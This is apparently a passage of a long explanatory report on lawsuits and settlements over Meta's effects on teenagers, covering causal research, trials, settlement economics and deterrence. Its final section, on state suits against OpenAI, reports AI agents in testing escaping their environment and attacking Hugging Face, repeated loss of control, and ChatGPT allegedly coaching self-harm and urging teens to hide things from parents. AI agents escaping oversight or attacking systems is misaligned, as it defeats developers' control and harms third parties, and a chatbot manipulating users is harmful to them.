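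In nuisance and negligence cases, the usual test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. New Mexico's Judge Biedscheid applied similar reasoning when he held Meta liable despite the other pressures on teenagers' mental health.

### What happens when people stop using the apps

Unhappiness may lead people to use social media more, so comparing heavy and light users cannot show whether the unhappiness or the heavy use came first. Researchers can avoid this problem by paying randomly chosen users to leave an app.

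*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. About a quarter were paid $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

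People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations compared with the others, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. An improvement of 0.041 would move someone from scoring higher than 50% of people to scoring higher than 51.6%. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Instagram for five extra weeks achieved about 15% of that, and leaving Facebook about 22%.

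The Instagram result is also less certain than the Facebook one. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met their standard for significance. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, stressed this point.

The effect was larger among women aged 18 to 24, who improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram. This is the trial's most relevant finding for the states because these women were the users most similar to the teenage girls in their complaint. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the effect differed by age and sex was borderline.

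The trial also recorded how some participants used the time they saved. On average, those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps, so the trial mostly compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other phone apps. If those apps are just as bad for people, the result understates the benefit of giving up social media altogether. The switch to other apps also supports Meta's complaint that limits on its own apps will send teenagers elsewhere.

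Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and a stressful election period may not resemble ordinary life. Meta employees were co-authors, but unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Meta had run its own test, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. In a filing that Reuters reported on in November 2025, the school districts' lawyers said that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The lawyers said Meta then dropped the research and blamed the results on negative media coverage. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. The result is in the same direction as the later trial's, but outside researchers could not examine the study when Meta abandoned it.

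Smaller trials have tested time limits instead of abstinence, and such limits are closer to what the settlement requires. Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth with Emotional Distress*, asked half of 220 Canadians aged 17 to 25 to limit their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks. The limited group averaged 78 minutes a day, against 188 in the other group, and felt better about their appearance and weight. All participants already had symptoms of anxiety or depression, and few were under 18. One of the researchers, Gary Goldfield, later became an expert witness for families suing the companies.

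### Facebook's arrival at universities

A trial that removes one person from Facebook leaves that person's friends on it, but economists could study the effect on whole communities because Facebook opened to some American colleges months or years before others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to a national health survey before and after Facebook reached their college. Its arrival worsened their mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers attributed mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

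The students were mostly adults, and the Facebook they joined in 2004 and 2005 had no news feed, as Allcott and colleagues point out. The study therefore offers some support for the states' argument about like counts and social comparison, but almost none for their argument about endless feeds.

### What surveys of teenagers add

Most research on younger teenagers consists of surveys. The US Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) relied heavily on one that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health, even after the researchers allowed for the teenagers' mental health at the start. Other differences between heavy and light users, such as trouble at home, could still explain part of the gap.

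In *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) analyzed British surveys that followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and again at 19 for both. But lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later, which suggests that each affects the other.

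When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own participants, the answers differed from the experimental results, and the errors did not all run in one direction. So surveys may exaggerate the harm or hide it.

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the research for its 2024 report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. The committee concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but it accepted that particular features and uses can harm some young people.

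### Where researchers disagree

Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, told the Harvard Gazette in *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* that there is "a consensus that the platforms are causing harm". That claim is too strong if it means a large effect on most teenagers. Sandvig has stronger evidence for singling out the settlement's block from midnight to 6am, because researchers have found that the apps disrupt sleep. The case for the block also doesn't depend on settling whether social media causes depression.

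Researchers who think social media is a substantial cause of teenagers' distress and those who think its effect is small or mixed often accept similar estimates of the average effect of one person's use. They disagree about whether those estimates are a good guide to social media's effect on a generation.

An average can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose that an app makes 5% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the 2025 trial. The average would be the same if the app made every user slightly worse off. Sceptics can fairly reply that the possibility of a badly affected minority is not evidence that it exists, and that researchers should be able to identify who belongs to it. The result for young women is a start toward identifying such a group, but it needs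 to be confirmed in a trial designed to test it.

Those who see a larger effect also argue that social media has changed teenage life for everyone, including those who stay off it. A girl who deletes Instagram still has friends who are looking at their phones, and she may not hear about their plans. A trial that takes individuals off social media cannot measure this, but the college study partly captures it. Its estimate is only somewhat larger than the trial's, though it covers a much simpler product.

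Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. For people of that age, leaving Instagram for five weeks had a benefit about 17% as large as that decline, but Allcott and colleagues warn against treating this as Instagram's share of the decline. A break that short cannot show the effect of growing up with the app.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. Because the ban applies to a whole age group, it comes closer than trials of individuals to testing a collective change. But it covers the entire country at once, so researchers have no Australians of the same age outside it for comparison, and many children may get around it. If teenagers' mental health improves or worsens, it will be difficult to say how much the ban contributed.

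On present evidence, using one of these apps probably has a small harmful effect on average, and a larger effect on some young women is plausible. The research described here does not show that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. It also does not separate the effects of Meta's filters or weak time limits from the effects of the posts people see, a distinction that matters in court because of Section 230.

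### How disputed science reaches a jury

Personal injury plaintiffs have to prove both general causation, which means that the product can cause the kind of injury in question, and specific causation, which means that it caused this particular plaintiff's injury. Both usually require expert witnesses, and a judge decides whether the experts' methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony.

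In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, ruled on whether 11 experts on general causation could testify. The companies said these experts had picked convenient studies, ignored other explanations and failed to separate the effects of design from those of users' posts. Kuhl admitted all but one, though she barred them from testifying about the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*.

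Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) explains the standard through two earlier disputes. In one, a railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. A trial judge excluded the son's experts because no study had established the link. An appeal court reversed the decision, holding that studies can show only an association and that experts may use their judgement to infer a cause. In the other, the courts rejected an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He had relied on a single trial, whose report warned that the finding might be a false positive, and had ignored human studies that found no link.

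A judge applying these rulings checks an expert's reasoning and "does not resolve scientific controversies", so the jury can accept a causal claim that many researchers consider unproven. *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that defends companies, objects to this. It argues that Gonzalez Rogers, who admitted much of the similar testimony in the federal cases, should have required a more reliable link between the research and particular design features. The gap in the evidence is real, but a court that waited for scientists to agree would leave people injured by a new product without a remedy for years.

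### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of the California cases to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. According to DW, she started watching YouTube at 6 and joined Instagram at 9. She said she became addicted and that this damaged her mental health. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, according to Fortune (2026). Jurors had to decide whether each company was careless in designing or operating its platform, and whether that carelessness was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube also required them to decide whether the company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, whether a reasonable company would have warned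 users, and whether its failure to warn them was also a substantial factor in the harm. The jurors answered yes to every question.

Jurors could answer yes to these questions without deciding how social media affects teenagers in general, and even if they thought other things in Kaley's life contributed more to her problems. Her lawyers said the jury split 10 to 2, MLex reported. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70% of each sum, or $4.2 million in total. That amount is trivial for Meta, but similar awards in thousands of cases would be expensive.

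Kuhl's court refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). On 30 October, during jury selection in the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled with the plaintiff, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

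### The Breathitt County settlement

Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students, had to prove a longer chain of causes. It argued that the companies' design choices led to compulsive use, that this disrupted its schools, and that the disruption cost it money.

The *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes evidence from a school district. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of the district's sixth graders, who are mostly 11 or 12, said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". A counsellor said she spent most of her day dealing with the effects of social media. The district had spent $62,330 on items such as phone holders and monitoring software, and $2,183 repairing damage from a TikTok challenge. It estimated that the time staff had lost was worth between $2.2 million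 and $3 million.

The estimate of lost teaching time was the weakest part of this evidence. It came from a survey that asked teachers how many minutes a day they had lost to "social media" at various points since 2014. Few people could remember that accurately, and there was no way to tell from the answers how much time was lost because of weak parental controls and how much because of the posts students were looking at. Gonzalez Rogers still held that a jury could infer the connection. Under Kentucky law, circumstantial evidence is enough if it makes a cause probable rather than just possible, and the district did not have to divide the blame between companies or features.

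In late March she also barred the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media does not harm children, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The ruling made a trial riskier for them, regardless of what the research showed.

All four companies settled before trial. Besides Meta's $9 million, Snap and TikTok paid $8 million each and YouTube just over $2 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026). YouTube also agreed to train teachers to use its videos in class. Diana Novak Jones of Reuters reported that none of the companies had to admit liability.

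JURIST's *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health* (2026) reported that the district had sought more than $60 million. Its past losses came to about $3 million at most, so most of the demand must have been for the 15-year mental health programme it wanted the companies to fund. The $27 million settlement was roughly nine times the past losses and more than the district's annual budget. The companies may have feared paying for the programme, or setting an expensive example for the other school districts waiting to sue. Either concern could explain the amount, even if none of the companies accepted that their apps had caused the harm.

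## Whether penalties and court orders change company behaviour

Economists judge a penalty from the viewpoint of a company deciding whether to break the law. The company weighs a fairly certain gain against a penalty it may never have to pay. Gary Becker based the modern theory of deterrence on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968).

### The theory in numbers

In its standard form, a penalty deters when:

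penalty × probability of having to pay ≥ harm done

Suppose a company can earn $60 million from a misleading claim that costs its customers $100 million. If one in four such companies is penalized, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of only $25 million, so the claim is still profitable. The penalty would have to be $400 million for the expected cost to match the harm.

A government that only wants to remove the motive for breaking the law can base the penalty on the company's gain instead of the harm. In this example, $240 million would be enough, because a quarter of it equals the $60 million gain.

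Whether a penalty is based on harm or gain matters when misconduct earns a company more than it costs other people. If the same claim earned $150 million and the company had a one-in-four chance of paying a $400 million penalty, it would still come out $50 million ahead on average. Removing the financial motive would take a $600 million penalty. Some economists accept the lower penalty because the company could in principle compensate everyone it harmed and still profit. Consumer law makes no exception for profitable deception, so the penalty should at least cancel the gain.

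The formula also treats the company as one person, but shareholders bear the penalty while managers make the decisions. Shareholders did sue over the board's failures in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the case settled in November 2025 for $190 million, according to PPC Land. That is less than 4% of what the company had paid the FTC over its privacy practices.

### What the guaranteed payments cost Meta

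Meta's instalments run until 2035, so their face value of $12.2 billion overstates their cost. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar due in January 2035 was worth about 67 cents in September 2026. Discounting each instalment this way and adding the one-off payments gives a present value of about $10.3 billion, or about $10.0 billion at 6%.

Meta (2026) had forecast a charge of roughly $10 billion and recorded one of $9.89 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Both figures are so close to the present value of the guaranteed payments that the charge probably covers only those payments and not the contingent ones.

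The settlement's present value is about 19 days of Meta's 2025 sales, or about 5% of the $201 billion in revenue reported by the Associated Press. It is about 12% of the $83.3 billion in operating profit that Meta reported for that year. The charge cut operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 from $22.9 billion to $13.0 billion, but revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier. Meta also spent $34.9 billion on capital projects that quarter, so the whole settlement costs it less than an average month of that spending. Patton (2026) also presents the amount as small for Meta in the headline *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

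Tax deductions for restitution can further reduce the cost of a settlement. Companies generally cannot deduct money they pay a government over a possible violation of law, but restitution is one exception. NAAG's *The Impact of Recent Tax Law Changes on Consumer Protection Settlements* explains that the rule covers consumer settlements even when the company admits nothing. The tax law firm Wood LLP thought Amazon probably could not deduct the $1 billion penalty in its $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2025, but called the $1.5 billion in restitution "a different matter".

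If Meta deducts only the half of its payments that the states must report as restitution, it saves about $1.1 billion in present value at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, which reduces the settlement's cost to about $9.2 billion. If the states had called the full amount a penalty, Meta would have saved nothing. In effect, federal taxpayers may cover about a tenth of the settlement.

Meta may not get the tax saving, because labelling a payment as repair for harm does not by itself make it deductible. Meta also has to show that the money repairs harm, and the tax authorities could question that if a state can spend its share as it likes. Tax Notes raised a similar issue about a Google settlement that gave states the same freedom, and reported that lawmakers were annoyed at companies shifting part of such costs to the public.

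### How investors reacted

Meta's shares rose by as much as 4% on the day of the settlement, according to TIKR's *Meta Stock Surges as Company Reaches Major Settlement with State Attorneys General*. A 4% rise on a market value of about $1.5 trillion is roughly $60 billion, almost six times the present value of the guaranteed payments, so investors had evidently feared a much worse outcome.

A rising share price does not show that the penalty failed to deter, because fear of the trial may already have lowered the price. The full cost to shareholders would include any such earlier fall. Snap's share price is more informative about the rest of the industry. It fell by more than 8%, presumably because investors thought Snap might have to accept a similar deal.

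On 21 October, hours after the judge in New Mexico set the $25 billion privacy penalty, Meta published its quarterly results and its shares rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the penalty, but it does show that good advertising figures can easily outweigh a very large penalty in the share price.

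### Whether the sum is large enough to deter

The theory calls for comparing the settlement with what Meta gained from the conduct, rather than with its total revenue, which makes the settlement look trivial. Teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's revenue, according to Kiplinger's *Meta’s Business Set to Escape Lawsuits Unscathed*. At Meta's average profit margin, that is at most about $0.8 billion a year in operating profit, or $8 billion over ten years. By this measure, Meta will pay the states more than it earned in a decade from all its teenage users, including those it never misled or harmed.

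The settlement looks like a weaker deterrent once the probability of paying is included. Around 2020, when Meta was making many of the disputed decisions, it had good reason to expect that Section 230 would defeat a case like this one. If Meta had put the chance of paying at one in four, a $10.3 billion settlement would have had an expected cost of about $2.6 billion. That would have removed the motive only if the unlawful practices produced less than about a third of the $8 billion. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share.

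Counting only the profit Meta makes from users while they are teenagers also leaves out much of their value to the company. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, wrote that teenagers matter to Meta because of their "lifetime value", and that the settlement leaves this intact, according to Kiplinger. About four million Americans turn 13 each year. If all of them joined Instagram, ten years of new users would be worth about $11 billion, at the $270 each cited in the states' complaint. This overstates the unlawful gain, because many would have joined even if Instagram had been honest and less compulsive. But Meta's revenue has more than tripled since 2018, and each user is probably worth more now.

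The settlement looks much too small relative to the harm. If the settling states had received as much per resident as New Mexico's nuisance fund provides, they would have received about $77 billion, more than seven times the present value of the guaranteed payments. This comparison is crude because it scales up one judge's estimate, which also covers sexual exploitation, and researchers disagree about how much harm the apps cause. Payments to families and school districts will also add to Meta's total. But even half of the $77 billion would be far more than the states received.

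The settlement may well be large enough to make the disputed practices unprofitable in hindsight, but it is probably too small to make Meta pay for the harm. A company that expects to avoid penalties in most such cases would also give it much less weight when deciding how to act.

### What happened after earlier settlements

*Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) lists recent payments by technology companies, including the two Texas deals below. The older cases have a longer record to examine.

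| Case | Payment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies and 46 states, 1998 | About $206 billion over 25 years | Prices rose and youth smoking fell sharply |
| Facebook and the FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | A larger privacy programme, then new FTC accusations in 2023 |
| Meta and Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Facebook had already shut down the disputed system in 2021 |
| Google and Texas, 2025 | $1.375 billion | No new product changes required |
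| Juul and the states, 2021–2023 | Over $1 billion | Youth vaping had mostly fallen before the main deals |

#### Tobacco

The big cigarette makers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, the month of the settlement. Smokers therefore paid much of the settlement's cost, and the higher price itself discouraged smoking, especially among teenagers with little money. In a federal survey of high-school students, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003.

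Researchers cannot attribute the whole decline to the settlement, because states were also raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors in the same years. Almost every state had settled, so there was no unaffected group of states for comparison. Researchers could, however, measure the effect of "truth", a national advertising campaign that the settlement funded, because it reached some areas more than others. In a 2005 study, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues used that variation to estimate that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

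Most states spent very little of the money on similar work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that from 2000 to 2005 states allocated about 30% to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and 3.5% to tobacco control. The Meta agreement likewise only suggests how states should spend their shares.

The restrictions on marketing ended the use of cartoon characters and billboards, but Charles King and Michael Siegel reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that the deal had done little to reduce young people's exposure to cigarette advertisements in magazines. The industry's total spending on marketing more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, and much of it went on discounts that offset the price rise.

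Much of this effect came from higher prices, but Meta's settlement cannot make Instagram more expensive for a 14-year-old because the app is free. The settlement can affect teenagers only through the changes to the product or through how states use the money. The magazine advertisements are a closer parallel, since a company that loses one channel has a reason to use another, and Meta's time limit does not cover long videos or messaging.

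#### Facebook and the FTC

The FTC's 2019 case is the most direct test because it also involved Meta, which the FTC accused of violating an earlier order. Facebook had accepted that privacy order in 2012 without paying a fine. Meta paid the $5 billion penalty in April 2020, when a stricter order took effect. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, making it proportionally larger than the 2026 settlement.

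In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order as well, in part by misleading parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed this. If the accusation is right, even a record penalty did not keep Meta in full compliance for three years. The order's conduct terms did have an effect, though. They required a privacy committee on the board, regular certifications by Zuckerberg and outside assessments for 20 years. Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which would mean that complying with the order has cost it more than the penalty.

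TikTok's record is similar. In 2019 its predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million over children's data and accepted a court order. The Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that the company had kept breaking COPPA. TikTok settled for $400 million in August 2026, about 70 times the original sum, and the department then moved to cancel the 2019 order, according to PPC Land. The larger penalty may make TikTok more careful, but cancelling the order would remove a means of detecting and punishing any later violations.

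#### Texas and Juul

In November 2021, after agreeing to pay $650 million in a private lawsuit under an Illinois law, Facebook announced the end of its face-recognition system. Texas sued Meta in 2022 for capturing people's facial data without consent, so Meta's payment to Texas cannot have caused that decision, though the prospect of more claims like the one in Illinois may have. Google said its Texas settlement, over location tracking and other data practices, concerned policies it had changed long before. Other companies may take the two settlements as a warning about Texas law, but they provide almost no evidence that paying a state changes a company's behaviour.

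Juul, the e-cigarette company, was in a much weaker position than Meta and came close to bankruptcy in 2022, the year it agreed to the first of its large multistate settlements. By then, most of the fall in teenage vaping had already happened. In the federal survey, the share of high-school students reporting current use fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 14.1% in 2022. During that period, Juul withdrew its fruit and mint flavours, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21, and the pandemic closed schools. Many of the teenagers who still vaped had moved to other brands, and by 2023 the most popular was Elf Bar, a disposable device. Juul's experience makes it plausible that teenagers will leave Meta for apps without limits, as Meta argues, though the company has an interest in making that argument.

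### Conduct terms, documents and further lawsuits

The court order makes Meta more likely to be penalised for future breaches, because an auditor will look for them every year and the states no longer have to prove from the beginning that a practice is unlawful. For the features it covers, the order probably deters Meta more than the penalty instalments do, since Meta owes those regardless of what it does next.

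Rossini (2026) argues in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the redesign matters more than the payment, which even at its maximum is only about 1% of the revenue Meta can expect over the decade. The new defaults are especially important because they work without a teenager or parent having to find a setting. Rossini also warns that a redesign can become "another form of marketing" if nobody verifies its effects.

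The new terms may not cost Meta much. Teenagers average about an hour a day on Instagram, half the new limit, and Khan expects the changes to trim their time on Meta's apps "only marginally". A large group could still be spending three or four hours a day, and the states were most worried about those users. Based on Meta's estimate from Project Daisy, hiding like counts for everyone would cost roughly $2 billion a year at today's advertising revenue. The settlement hides them only for teenagers, who bring in so little revenue that the cost may be closer to $20 million, which is partly why the states were able to obtain the change.

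Internal documents can keep affecting a company after it has paid a penalty. Tobacco industry files made public by lawsuits in the 1990s helped the Justice Department win a racketeering case against the companies in 2006. *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026) quotes Isabel Sunderland of Issue One, a political reform group, who thinks the thousands of documents from the Meta trials will help legislators write better laws and defend them in court. The documents will also help other plaintiffs, who can now start with evidence that took the states years to obtain. The settlement limited this effect by ending the trial early. As Rossini points out, the public lost part of the record, including whatever Zuckerberg would have said under oath.

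The threat of more lawsuits is harder to separate from other pressures on Meta. Instagram introduced its teen accounts in September 2024, almost two years before Meta agreed to pay the states, so the settlement payment cannot have caused the change. The states' lawsuit, filed eleven months before the accounts were introduced, may have prompted it, but Congress was also debating a child-safety bill and several states had passed their own laws. Meta's legal chief, C.J. Mahoney, told analysts that the deal "puts to rest a big chunk of litigation", but in October its finance chief, Susan Li, still warned them about youth-related trials in the coming months. As long as those trials continue, Meta has a reason to improve its apps beyond what the states required.

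### A cost of doing business, or a change in the industry

Some people call the settlement a cost of doing business, and Meta can easily afford it. The company can pay each instalment from about a week's profit, it left its other financial forecasts unchanged, and its investors were relieved. The phrase also implies that the conduct was worth the money, which is doubtful. Meta earns little from teenagers in the short term, and an executive who proposes a feature that keeps them scrolling now has to weigh a small gain against the risk of another case on this scale. The conduct is most likely to have been worth it if Meta's real aim is to win users at 13 and keep them for life.

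The claim that the settlement will change the whole industry rests mostly on other efforts to restrict children's use of social media. Bond reports that states from New York to Utah have passed restrictions, and that several countries plan to follow Australia's ban for under-16s. Most of this began before Meta settled. TikTok's September deal with Alabama is better evidence, because it copied some of Meta's terms almost word for word. TikTok was days from a trial and might have accepted limits anyway. But without Meta's example, it would probably not have chosen the same two-hour limit and midnight block.

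Researchers will struggle to measure how the settlement affects teenagers. Comparing states that signed with those that did not, before and after the product changes take effect in early 2027, would not show what would have happened without intervention, because Florida can now enforce its own ban on younger teenagers' accounts, New Mexico has a separate court order, and Texas has its own deal with Meta. A better test would follow teenagers who spent more than two hours a day on Meta's apps before the limit, to see how much of that time moved to TikTok, YouTube or long videos on Instagram itself. Researchers would need data from Meta's rivals as well as from Meta, and the settlement gives the states no right to collect data from those rivals.

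## What states have done so far about AI developers

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit came less than three months after the Meta settlement and relies on two of the same legal grounds, a broad consumer statute and public nuisance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

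California was at least the tenth state to sue OpenAI in 2026. Unlike California, most of the others sued over what ChatGPT tells its users.

### California's case against OpenAI

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two statutes on its title page. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the unfair competition law that California also used against Meta, covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

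The deception claim resembles the one against Meta. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it was removing safeguards from the models it was testing and failing to follow its own policies. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that OpenAI exaggerated its control over the danger. It can't easily argue that OpenAI hid the danger, because the company had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

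The nuisance claim treats unsafe testing as a threat to everyone who relies on a connected computer. California's most striking evidence is OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to interpret because, according to the state, OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint describes several serious ones, including one inside OpenAI's own systems, but others may have been minor.

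California is asking a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also wants civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title doesn't list them. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, so if a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. As in the Meta case, the total would be large only if the judge counted violations by the number of people misled.

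OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Pointing to other labs is a poor answer to the deception claim, because their difficulties do not make OpenAI's assurances true. It may help more against the nuisance claim if the court asks what a careful developer would have done.

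Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which California disputes. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. Bonta sued about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, while in the Meta case nearly two years passed between the announcement of the investigation and the complaint.

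California had used a different power over OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so the company needed to satisfy Attorney General Bonta before it could restructure. In October 2025 he said his office had secured concessions, including a promise to make safety a priority (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The state got those promises without a lawsuit, but it could not use the same power against most of OpenAI's competitors because few AI developers have a charity in their corporate structure.

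Other states also wanted information about the July attack. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 that demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the state attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas California's complaint describes a test that went wrong. The difference matters legally because most consumer law concerns products that a company offers to the public.

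### Nine other states and ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses both of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

Florida's case uses more legal theories than California's. Its ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a product's maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took care. Florida also wants an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent,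 as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, and the state is also asking for damages and disgorgement.

Florida has sued Altman personally, whereas the 29 states did not name Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant in their federal complaint. A judgment against an executive could affect the person who made the decisions as well as the shareholders. To win such a judgment, Florida will have to connect Altman to particular acts or statements.

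Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight rely on their consumer-protection laws and seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that it urges teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

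These lawsuits allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This deception claim is easier to bring than a claim about any single conversation, which is also why the states preferred to attack Meta's own statements. Some of the complaints also cover AI agents that attacked other companies. Idaho's complaint goes furthest and mentions "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse", a harm that a consumer court would struggle to measure.

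The eight states coordinated their announcement but filed separately, each in its own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said filing separately let each state use its own consumer fraud act, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Her Nebraska counterpart, Mike Hilgers, wanted parents from his state on the jury. Separate trials cost more than one shared trial, but a single unfavourable ruling, such as Judge Gonzalez Rogers's on Meta's design features, cannot weaken every state's case at once. OpenAI will also have to defend itself under eight sets of rules for counting violations.

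OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content, and everything the states complain about may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is much safer. In October, Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

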